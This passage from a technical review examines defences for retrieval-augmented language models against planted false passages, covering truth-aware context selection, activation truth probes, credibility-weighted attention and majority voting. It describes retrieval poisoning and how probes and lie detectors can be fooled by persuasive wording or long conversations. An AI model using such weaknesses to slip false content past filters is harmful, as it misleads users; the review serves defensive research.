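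Mistral 7B gained more than Llama. With one item, its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 77.1% using the token version and to 78.1% using the sentence version. Yu and colleagues compared the selection strategies only on Llama, so it is unknown how much of Mistral's gain came from discarding.

### Rejecting falsehoods at the cost of corrections

Accuracy combines two opposite effects. The table separates them into the acceptance rate for true information (TA) and the resistance rate for untruthful information (UR), both in per cent, with one item or passage per question.

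| Model and method | TruthfulQA, TA | TruthfulQA, UR | ConflictQA, TA | ConflictQA, UR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 76.3 | 13.7 | 97.4 | 12.2 |
| With TACS, token version | 43.4 | 85.8 | 95.7 | 24.9 |
| With TACS, sentence version | 43.7 | 74.9 | 83.9 | 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.4 | 22.6 | 98.8 | 12.8 |
| With TACS, token version | 44.9 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 17.3 |
| With TACS, sentence version | 46.3 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 58.5 |

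(The paper gives 64.3% as the average of TA and UR for Llama's sentence version on TruthfulQA, but the two printed rates average 59.3%. One of the three figures must be wrong, and the UR may really be 84.9%.)

On TruthfulQA, the token version made Llama far better at resisting falsehoods, but the model then accepted fewer than half of the corrections it needed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of the information is false. Assuming that true information never makes the model lose an answer it already knew, these rates suggest that Llama with TACS would be right roughly 75% of the time with true information and 49% with false information. Those figures average 62%, close to the 62.5% that Yu and colleagues measured, so the assumption seems reasonable.

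Without TACS, the corresponding figures are 88.8% and 10.3%. TACS therefore raises accuracy only when more than about a quarter of the items are false. If one item in ten were false, TACS would lower accuracy from about 81% to 73%. A lower threshold would reduce this loss but let more falsehoods through.

ConflictQA is closer to that situation, because 79.0% of its opposing passages are true. A model that always chose the passage's answer would be right 79.0% of the time, and Llama 2-Chat's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 79.9%. TACS raised it to 81.3% with the token version and 81.2% with the sentence version. Mistral's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.2% with the token version and 81.0% with the sentence version.

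The sentence version made Llama's UR on ConflictQA almost five times as high. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, because a fifth of the passages were false and the model lost some of the corrections in the true ones. The average of TA and UR, which gives true and false passages equal weight, rose from 54.8% to 71.3%.

### Choosing the threshold

Yu and colleagues chose different thresholds because the two datasets have different shares of true information. The odds that a passage is false, given the votes v, are

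P(false | v) / P(true | v) = [P(v | false) / P(v | true)] × [P(false) / P(true)]

On TruthfulQA, true and false items are equally common, so the last factor is 1 and TACS should hide an item whenever its votes are more typical of false items than of true ones. On ConflictQA, true passages outnumber false ones by about four to one, so a passage is more likely to be false than true only if its votes are more than about four times as typical of a false passage as of a true one. This justifies a stricter test for hiding passages.

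As with the confidence thresholds, developers seldom know the share of false passages in advance. This share can also vary between questions, for example when an attacker floods one topic with false pages. An operator could estimate it from a sample of checked passages, but Yu and colleagues don't report how well TACS works when the threshold doesn't suit the actual share.

Using a fixed threshold may itself be a problem. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) found that certain activations were consistently higher for the true answer to a question than for an untrue one, and others consistently lower. But the general level of these activations differed between questions, so the values for true and untrue answers overlapped when the questions were pooled. TACS uses whole lists of activations rather than single values, so the finding may not apply to its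 SVMs. If it does, ranking statements about the same question would work better than comparing each with a fixed threshold, but a system with only one passage would have nothing to rank.

### Answers in the model's own words

Two other tests on TruthfulQA did not use the pair of options. The first compared the probabilities that the model gave to all the listed answers. With two items of information, Llama gave the highest probability to the best answer 29.7% of the time, and the token version of TACS raised this to 37.2%. With one item, the token version lowered the rate from 50.6% to 48.8%, although a broader average of three measures rose from 44.5% to 46.3%.

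In the second test, the model wrote its own answers, and GPT-3 models trained for the purpose judged whether they were true and informative. With one item, Llama's combined score rose from 51.6% to 53.2% with the token version and 55.4% with the sentence version. ITI lowered it to 49.9%. Both gains were much smaller than those in the test with two options.

In one example, the question is whether mastering a sport makes you smarter in school. Three of the four items in the context claim that it does, so a method that counted agreeing passages would answer incorrectly. Without TACS, Llama 2-Chat followed the majority. Both versions of TACS kept only the fourth item, which reports no strong scientific evidence for such an effect, and the model then answered correctly.

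TACS can also lead to a new error. On the porcupine question, the context contained the true statement about tails and the false one about firing quills. Without TACS, Llama 2-Chat repeated the false statement. With the token version of TACS, it answered that porcupines do not have the ability to attack, apparently because the mask had also hidden the true statement, or enough of it to make it useless.

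Some of the labels are also questionable. For the question of whether tap water is safe to drink, the dataset marks "Yes, tap water is safe to drink" as untruthful and "I have no comment" as truthful. With the sentence version, the model answered "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but doesn't answer the question.

### What the classifiers may have learned

TACS depends on classifiers that detect truth, but correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA also differ in style, which is easier to detect. Many correct answers deny a claim or decline to answer, such as "Almost no movies are outlawed", "Very few books are still banned in California" and "I have no comment". Incorrect answers often make a bold claim. A classifier could tell many of them apart by style, and it would then also do well on the test half, which has the same style as the training half.

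The order of the prompt makes this more likely. In the multiple-choice prompts that Yu and colleagues used for training, the information comes before the question, so the activations at its tokens can't reflect the question. Some items make no sense without the question. One false item reads only "The Exorcist", offered as a film that Canada still bans for violence. A title alone is neither true nor false, so a classifier that marks it correctly must be using some other clue or guessing.

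A test on differently written statements would help settle this. Yu and colleagues trained separate classifiers for TruthfulQA and ConflictQA and don't report testing either set on the other dataset. ConflictQA resembles retrieved text more closely because it has full paragraphs rather than short answers, and TACS gained much less there. Yu and colleagues leave combining TACS with an actual search system to future work.

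The SVMs trained on Llama 2-Chat also improved results for Llama 2, the model from which Meta developed Llama 2-Chat, and for Vicuna 7B, a different chat model developed from Llama 2. With the token version and two items of information, the average of the three probability measures rose from 30.3% to 40.1% for Llama 2 and from 37.1% to 45.6% for Vicuna. Classifiers trained on Vicuna's own activations did a little better, at about 49%.

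Successful transfer between such closely related models doesn't show that all models represent truth in the same way. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only moderately, so activations in Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat still have much the same meaning. *The Truth Stays in the Family* also relies on models being related. It uses truth scores from a base model to rank the attention heads in models developed from it, such as LLaVA-1.5, which adds image input to Vicuna. Yu and colleagues released classifiers for Llama 2-Chat 7B and a variant called Honest Llama, so developers working with an unrelated model would have to train their own.

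### A retest on larger models

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of TACS on six Llama and Qwen models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA and statements from CounterFact. All the information they supplied was false, such as a CounterFact statement that a Korean actress's mother tongue is French.

They compared TACS with their own method, DePass, which splits the activations at each token into contributions from that token and all earlier ones. A suspicious signal at one word may come mostly from an earlier word, so DePass removes the words that contribute most to such signals. Both methods removed the same number of tokens from each prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

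| Model | Dataset | No information | False information | With TACS | With DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | TruthfulQA | 66.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 83.6 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | CounterFact | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
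| Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA | 90.0 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | CounterFact | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

For every model and dataset, TACS was more accurate than leaving the false information in place but less accurate than providing no information. It typically recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. DePass did better than TACS in ten of the twelve comparisons but was also less accurate than providing no information. Hiding every passage would therefore have beaten both methods, although it would fail if some passages were true. Hong and colleagues didn't test true passages, so their results don't show how many corrections either method would lose.

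The retest also differs from TACS. Hong and colleagues used a different kind of classifier, logistic regression, and averaged all the layers from the tenth onwards instead of the best five. They deleted suspect tokens instead of masking them. Their descriptions of how many tokens they deleted are also inconsistent. In the main results, it is 30% of the misleading tokens, but the appendix describes removing every token whose average probability of being untruthful was above 0.5.

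The difference in training tokens may matter more. Hong and colleagues trained their classifiers only on the last token of each prompt but applied them to every token. In the middle and later layers, the classifiers were often more than 90% accurate on last tokens from new prompts, yet the masks built from them left most of the damage. Early tokens may not yet carry the signal that the classifiers learned to detect in last tokens. Yu and colleagues trained on tokens from random positions, which should reduce this problem.

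### Asking a model to do the filtering

TACS needs access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service. Huang and colleagues therefore couldn't run it on GPT-4o. They also objected that it needs training data similar to the test questions. Instead, they asked the model to delete the untruthful sentences from a passage and then answer from what remained.

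This worked badly. GPT-4o's average score for situated faithfulness rose only from 53.9 with an ordinary prompt to 55.1, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 51.0 to 46.4. On FreshQA, which includes many changing facts, the deletions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with true passages from 93.7% to 81.3% and raised its accuracy with false passages only from 5.7% to 9.3%. Huang and colleagues list this method under the name TACS, but it doesn't use the classifiers, so its poor results are not evidence against the classifiers.

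GPT-4o did much better at judging a passage as a whole. When Huang and colleagues asked it whether the passage was correct, and used its closed-book answer when the verdict was no, the average rose to 72.4. With Llama 3 8B, the same procedure scored 53.1. This suggests that Llama 2-Chat's failure to judge information in Yu and colleagues' study was at least partly due to its small size. Neither study compares a capable model's activations with its own stated verdict, which is the relevant comparison for such a model.

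### Checking first what the model knows

TACS scores every statement, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. The SVMs still vote, but the votes then have no knowledge behind them. *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) describes a filter that tries to avoid this. It also uses classifiers trained on a model's internal representations, but it applies them in stages:

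1. The first classifier predicts whether the model knows the answer to the question.
2. The second checks whether each retrieved passage is helpful, whatever the first one predicted.
3. The third checks whether a passage contradicts the model's knowledge, but only for questions that the model seems to know.

The filter then drops the passages it classified as unhelpful or contradictory. It keeps or drops each passage as a whole, so it can't keep only the true part of a passage that mixes true and false statements, whereas TACS might.

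On a question about an obscure film, the third check wouldn't run, so any passage that looked helpful could reach the model, including a false one or a correct one that TACS might have hidden. The filter also doesn't protect passages that correct an outdated memory. In the Twitter case, the model would probably count as knowing the answer, so the third check could drop the correct passage.

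## Whether a model's internal signals reveal that a passage is false

Truth-aware context selection relies on probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as truth from a model's activations. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on short statements about misconceptions, but in a search system the probes would have to work on passages about any subject and in any style. They would also have to keep working after the model has read the persuasive text they are supposed to detect.

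Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### The case for a truth signal

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models simple true and false statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. They recorded the activations at the full stop after each statement and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the true and false statements formed separate groups.

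Their simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

where μ_true is the average activation for true statements and μ_false the average for false ones. A new statement counts as true if its activations, measured from the overall average, point in the same general direction as θ. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly.

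Adding or subtracting θ also changes the model's verdicts, even on a topic that wasn't used to compute it. Marks and Tegmark computed θ from statements about cities, then added it to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to the one it gives for true statements. Subtracting θ moved its verdict on true statements 97% of the way to "false".

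A probe that seems to detect truth might only detect text that the model rates as likely. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text that ended in either a very likely or a less likely token. It did worse than chance on some statements for which likelihood is a poor guide to truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the sentence false. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain the results. But shifting activations along the likelihood direction also changed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts considerably, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

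### New topics and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes from an earlier study did not generalise to statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark saw a related problem in their plots. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction that separated true from false negations of those statements. Training probes on both statements and their negations helped, because features such as a close association between Paris and France then no longer predicted whether a statement was true.

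In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested wider transfer on Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two further tests.

In the first test, the model answered a science or mathematics question, then changed its answer after a user claimed relevant expertise and stated a different one. The probes barely distinguished these changed answers from answers the model kept. In the second test, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as the lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that tracked only factual truth would score near 0 on this test, and one that tracked only obedience would score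 near 1. The actual score suggests the probes tracked neither consistently.

Both tests examined the model's own replies rather than a passage it was given, so they are indirect evidence about filters. They are still worrying, because a false web page may also claim expertise. Ying and colleagues restored high scores on every kind of data by training one probe on all of them together. This shows that the information was present in the activations, but a developer would need examples of each difficult situation in advance.

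A probe's score also depends on which token it reads. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests a truth probe on models playing characters who deny facts. The probe scored 0.628 at the last token of a statement and 0.900 at the token that ends the model's turn. But on a control test for compliance, the two versions scored 0.070 and 0.164, which suggests that they partly measured whether the model was following instructions.

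### New wording

A probe can fail on unfamiliar wording because it learned the wrong pattern, or because the model itself no longer separates true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated the second cause by training a new probe for each kind of altered text. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, translation into French and Spanish, and negation. In total, they trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

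For Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds of activation probe scored at least 0.96 on the original statements in a set of simple facts. The scores fell as alterations made the statements less predictable to the model. They also fell on multiple-choice questions that the model normally answers correctly, so being able to answer correctly does not guarantee a stable signal. Translation lowered the scores even though it did not make the text measurably less predictable.

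Negation did not lower the score of the more complex, non-linear probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the trained probes rather than from the model's representations. This distinction helps little in using TACS, because TACS applies already trained probes to text its developers have never seen.

It is unclear how serious the decline would be in practice. Haller and colleagues report it as a standardised slope of −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, the most robust model. With a single predictor, a fully standardised slope can't fall below −1, so these figures must be scaled differently and don't translate directly into lost AUROC. Retrieved pages are also rarely written like Yoda's speech. Typos and translations are more realistic, and a filter should at least pass tests on them.

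### How surrounding text changes the score

A probe that correctly classifies a sentence on its own may score it differently inside a passage, because the activations at each token depend on all the text before it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this in Llama 2 and OLMo models by placing premises before a claim. In one item, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The claim is that New York's shortest day is in June.

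One probe for Llama 2 7B, trained without premises, gave claims an average probability of being true of 0.50 when they stood alone. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78, and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24. These shifts are reasonable if the premises are true, but replacing the premises with random characters or unrelated statements moved the score about as far on average. Training a similar probe with premises roughly halved the effect of irrelevant text relative to that of relevant premises.

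Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for the premises along the probe's direction. Making supporting premises look less true lowered the probability of the claim by up to about ten percentage points. A false opening sentence that the model represents as true could therefore make the sentences that depend on it also look true. Instruction tuning may add to the problem, since in the later layers of OLMo 7B it made the model more likely to represent a premise as true simply because the text asserted it.

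*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), offers a possible reason for this influence. Its one-layer toy model learns from text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Learning to separate the two helps the model predict later text. If large models learn the same way, their truth signal partly reflects the kind of document in the input, so accurate sentences around a falsehood might make it harder to detect.

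Adding a passage to the prompt can change the direction that separates true from false in a model's activations. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models complete the same prompts with a true or a false verdict on a statement, and subtracted the activations for one verdict from those for the other. They did this with and without a passage and measured the angle between the two resulting directions. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle ones, but it never reached zero. TACS uses middle layers, which is the best choice on this evidence.

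Passages from ConflictQA that contradicted the model's memory turned the direction the most, by 13 to 22 degrees more than random or unrelated text did in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Adarsh and colleagues suggest treating an unusually large angle as a sign that a passage conflicts with the model's memory. The angle could not show whether the passage or the memory is wrong, and many of ConflictQA's opposing passages are true.

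### When a conversation reverses the signal

A long conversation can do more than turn the direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity. For each question i, they compared the probe's score φ for the factual answer with its score for the non-factual one, and added up the differences:

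margin = Σ_i [φ(factual answer to i) − φ(non-factual answer to i)]

A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

They first told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, which was enough to make the margin negative. A probe that had learned to detect the expected answer would behave this way. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe would have to rely on a signal that the instruction did not change.

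They then replayed conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions afterwards, but its margin on questions about chakras became negative. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the chakra conversation |
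|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The probe failed only on the subject under discussion, so a developer who checked it on general questions would have found nothing wrong. The same reversal occurred after a conversation about whether the model is conscious, though the right answers to those questions are more debatable. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the signal shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

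Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs, and their results with fiction fit that view. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly affected the margin, and one about a conscious language model affected it less than the conversations did. A retrieved page is like these stories in that the model has not previously endorsed its claims, but it presents those claims as fact. The study covers few conversations and no persuasive web pages, so it doesn't establish how far one false passage would move the signal. The risk is probably greater in a long chat, where the model may already have repeated the falsehood in its own replies.

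Scoring each sentence in a separate prompt would keep the rest of the passage from affecting the result. But it would take more computation, and many sentences make little sense alone. For example, no one can judge whether "He took over in October" is true without knowing who "he" is.

### Confidence in the answer

A simpler detector would look for uncertainty in the model's output, assuming that false passages increase it. Zhou, Medina and Chawla tested this assumption in a NeurIPS workshop paper, *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (2025), and found that misleading context often produced confident wrong answers. Their longer paper, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), gives the details.

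In one study, GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible but wrong versions of the supporting passages for 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Fanar1 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B each answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one. The important cases are the questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but usually got wrong after reading the misleading one.

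Their main measure, epistemic uncertainty, uses the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to the K highest-scoring next tokens:

EU = K / Σ_k (a_k + 1)

where a_k is the logit of token k. With K = 2, logits of 20 and 10 give an uncertainty of about 0.063, and logits of 40 and 10 give about 0.038. If a false passage made the models doubt themselves, this number should rise. In all three models it tended to fall instead, most of all in Gemma. Correct passages also lowered it on questions that the models had previously got wrong. Low uncertainty therefore accompanied both successful corrections and successful deceptions.

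The measure can report low uncertainty when the model is evenly split between two tokens. Two logits of 40, for example, give an even lower value, about 0.024. The comparison also uses only the most confident tokens in each reply, so it could miss uncertainty elsewhere. It still shows that a system can't treat a confident answer as evidence that the passage was true.

The longer paper then trains probes on the activations at tokens in the model's reply to predict whether the reply is correct. The table compares the best of three output-based scores with the best of four kinds of probe.

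| Model | TruthfulQA, output | TruthfulQA, probe | TriviaQA, output | TriviaQA, probe | Math, output | Math, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1 9B | 0.597 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.664 | 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.598 | 0.733 | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.791 | 0.834 |

The activations contained information that the output scores lacked, especially on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the advantage was small. According to the abstract, probing captures the shifts caused by misleading context, but these results apparently come from questions without misleading passages. They support using probes to find answers that a model gets wrong from memory, but they don't show that a probe would detect when a passage has misled the model.

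### Three things a truth score might measure

A high truth score might mean that a statement is true, that it agrees with the model's memory, or that its wording resembles that of true text. In ordinary test data, these three properties usually occur together, because most facts that models remember are correct and most correct statements in a dataset share a style. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

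*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained in contexts where the truth always determined the answer the model was supposed to give. Such a probe could be detecting either the truth or the expected answer, and testing it on more examples from the same contexts would not show which, because both explanations fit them equally well. Adding training contexts in which the two disagreed allowed a probe to recover the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the main model's final layer, though this probe also had more training data.

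The same approach could separate truth, memory and wording. An experimenter would train a probe on ordinary facts, leave it unchanged, and test it on statements for which the three explanations predict different scores:

| Statement | If it reads truth | If it reads memory | If it reads wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that changed after training, in plain prose | high | low | high |
| A popular misconception that the model believes, in plain prose | low | high | high |
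| A fact that the model knows, in awkward prose | high | high | low |
| A falsehood that the model would reject, in plain prose | low | low | high |

The Twitter case provides two sentences that differ only in the name, so style can't explain a difference between their scores. While Musk was CEO, "Elon Musk is the CEO of Twitter" was true but would have contradicted the memory of an open model whose training data ended before he took over, and "Jack Dorsey is the CEO of Twitter" was false but would have been familiar to it. Misconceptions would need more care, because training data also contains many corrections of popular errors. The experimenter should keep only the misconceptions that the model repeats when asked in several different ways.

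The test should also include events whose outcomes the model could not have learned, such as a match played after its training ended. One sentence would name the real winner, and another would name the loser as the winner. The teams should be chosen so that the model assigns both results about the same probability. A probe should then score the two sentences about the same, because the model's weights contain no information about the result. If the probe reliably separates them, the experimenter should look for a leak in the data before concluding that it detects truth.

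A probe would probably fail the test in the first row of the table, because it can only detect what the model has learned or can infer from the text. Even a probe that read the model's memory perfectly would reject the correction in the Twitter case. If the scores depended mostly on wording, the method would be even weaker, because a forger could get a false passage through the filter by writing well.

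An experimenter could measure a passage's influence by scoring every statement twice, once alone and once after a few persuasive paragraphs that support it. A large rise in the false statements' scores would show that the filter is most likely to accept a false passage when the passage is most convincing.

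## Filters that rate sources or compare passages with each other

A probe can't detect a false claim about something the model never learned. To detect one, a system needs outside evidence, such as a credibility rating for each passage or the other passages the search returned.

### Scaling attention by credibility

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a credibility score for every passage and reduces the influence of those that score low. Like the mask in truth-aware context selection, it changes how much attention later tokens give to a passage. But it can set weights between 0 and 1, and it changes only some of the model's attention heads, which are the attention calculations that each layer runs side by side. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads.

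The input is a question, its passages and their scores. The method has three steps:

1. The software rescales the score s_i of each passage to a weight w_i = (s_i − s_min) / (s_max − s_min), where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores for that question.
2. In the selected heads, it multiplies the attention on every token of passage i by w_i, leaves the question's tokens alone, and rescales the result so that the attention adds up to 1.
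3. The model answers the question.

Deng and colleagues select the heads in advance, using 100 questions that each come with one false passage. For each head h, they compute

IE_h = P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that the model gives to the false answer normally, and P₁ is the probability after they suppress the false passage in that head alone. They rank the heads by their average IE and use another 100 questions to decide how many to change. For Llama 3 8B, changing all of them lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%, even with perfect scores.

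The rescaling in step 1 makes each passage's weight relative to the other passages' scores. The lowest-scoring passage always gets a weight of 0, even if it is accurate, and the highest-scoring one always gets 1, even if every passage is false. With scores of 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, the selected heads would give no attention to the first two passages. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero.

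CrAM relies on scores produced elsewhere. In one set of tests, Deng and colleagues gave each Wikipedia passage a 10 and each false passage a 1, which assumes a perfect judge. In the other, GPT-3.5 scored every passage from 0 to 10. The scoring prompt, which appears in the longer preprint, *CrAM* (2024), has GPT-3.5 use its "internal knowledge" and doesn't mention the publisher, author or date, so the only outside evidence is another model's memory. GPT-3.5's scores separated true passages from false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.801.

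The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right one. The last four columns show results with one planted false passage added to the four from Wikipedia.

| Model and dataset | No passages | Four from Wikipedia | One false added | Low scorers excluded, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 20.6 | 33.1 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 36.9 |
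| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 55.7 | 64.3 | 36.8 | 57.7 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 20.3 | 28.9 | 11.9 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 50.4 | 62.5 | 28.0 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, Natural Questions | 7.2 | 27.6 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 29.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, TriviaQA | 28.0 | 55.3 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 52.9 |

When one of five passages was false, Llama 3 was less accurate than with no passages. CrAM recovered most of the loss, but so did the simpler method of excluding low-scoring passages. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 gained 14.7 points with GPT-3.5's scores, and exclusion accounted for 10.6 of them. The quality of the scores mattered more than the changes to attention. Replacing perfect scores with GPT-3.5's lowered CrAM's results by 6.0 to 8.5 points on the same dataset.

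With perfect scores, CrAM was sometimes more accurate than a model given only the four Wikipedia passages. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the false passages, which often mentioned the right answer while denying it. When they replaced the right answer in those passages with "xxx", Llama 3's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 36.9% to 33.8%. They ran this check only with perfect scores, so mentions of the right answer may also have inflated the results with GPT-3.5's scores.

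GPT-3.5 misjudged some of the passages, but Deng and colleagues don't report CrAM's results on those questions separately. In the Twitter case, if GPT-3.5 had learned from its training data that Dorsey was CEO, it could give the correct passage the lowest score, and CrAM would then suppress the correction. A newspaper's record of corrections or a passage's date would be better evidence, but a developer would have to collect it.

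### Separate answers and a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which limits the effect of false passages without using credibility scores. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, ten by default, or outputs "I don't know". A false passage can therefore affect only the answer drawn from it. The software then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

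Suppose a search for the Super Bowl LI halftime performer returns five passages. In the first case, four name Lady Gaga and one names Bosco. In the second, two name Lady Gaga and three name Bosco.

| Passages | Votes for Lady Gaga | Votes for Bosco | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four true, one false | 4 | 1 | Lady Gaga |
| Two true, three false | 2 | 3 | Bosco |

The model answers from each passage separately, so a false passage gets only one vote, however well written it is. If the model read all five passages together, a persuasive false one could change how it used the other four.

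This allows a guarantee. Suppose an attacker can add up to k′ false passages, which push the same number of genuine ones out of the results. The software counts the votes from the genuine passages that remain. The result can't change if

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

In the example, the guarantee holds only if the lead among genuine votes is greater than the number of false passages. The lead is 4 with one false passage and 3 with two, but only 2 with three, so the guarantee fails there. Genuine passages that don't contain the answer weaken it further. If there are two false passages and one of the three genuine ones is uninformative, the lead is only 2 and the attacker can force a tie. Useful passages must therefore outnumber false ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone.

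Free-text answers need more work, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. In the keyword version, the software extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps those with a count of at least

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then answers from the surviving keywords, without the passages. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers μ is 2, so a name that appears in only one answer is dropped. With the five answers in the example μ is 1, so "Bosco" would survive even in the first case. Raising α to 0.4 would remove it. In the second case, both names would still survive, and the model would receive them in alphabetical order without their counts.

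Another version adds up the next-token probabilities that the model gives for each passage separately. If the leading token isn't far enough ahead, this version can use the token that the model would choose without passages. It keeps more detail in long answers but needs access to the probabilities.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with passages from Google Search. The table shows the keyword version's percentage accuracy on short-answer RealTime QA questions, with ten passages. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions that the system would answer correctly whatever an attacker put in one passage.

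| Model | Ordinary prompt, no planted passage | RobustRAG, no planted passage | Ordinary prompt, one planted | RobustRAG, one planted | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 71 | 16 | 72 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 64 | 9 | 64 | 34 |

Guaranteed accuracy is lower than accuracy under an actual attack because it covers every possible attack. On multiple-choice questions, where the software only has to count votes, Mistral's guaranteed accuracy was 71%. An operator can't check the guarantee for a live question because the calculation requires the genuine passages and the right answer. Guaranteed accuracy fell as the number of false passages rose, reaching zero when five of the ten were false.

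Answering from each passage separately also loses information spread across passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither passage alone shows where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts. Grouping passages helps somewhat. When no passage was false, the probability version lowered Mistral's score on RealTime QA by 7 points, and groups of three removed that loss. But grouping weakens the guarantee, because one false passage can make its whole group's answer wrong.

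### Debate between passages

Majority voting also fails when a question has more than one right answer. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name. A majority vote would discard one of these correct answers.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* introduces a method for such questions, MADAM-RAG, in which copies of one model discuss the passages. The input is a question and its retrieved documents:

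1. Each copy, called an agent, reads one document and answers from it.
2. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's output alongside its own document and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The second and third steps repeat until no agent changes its answer, up to a maximum of three rounds.

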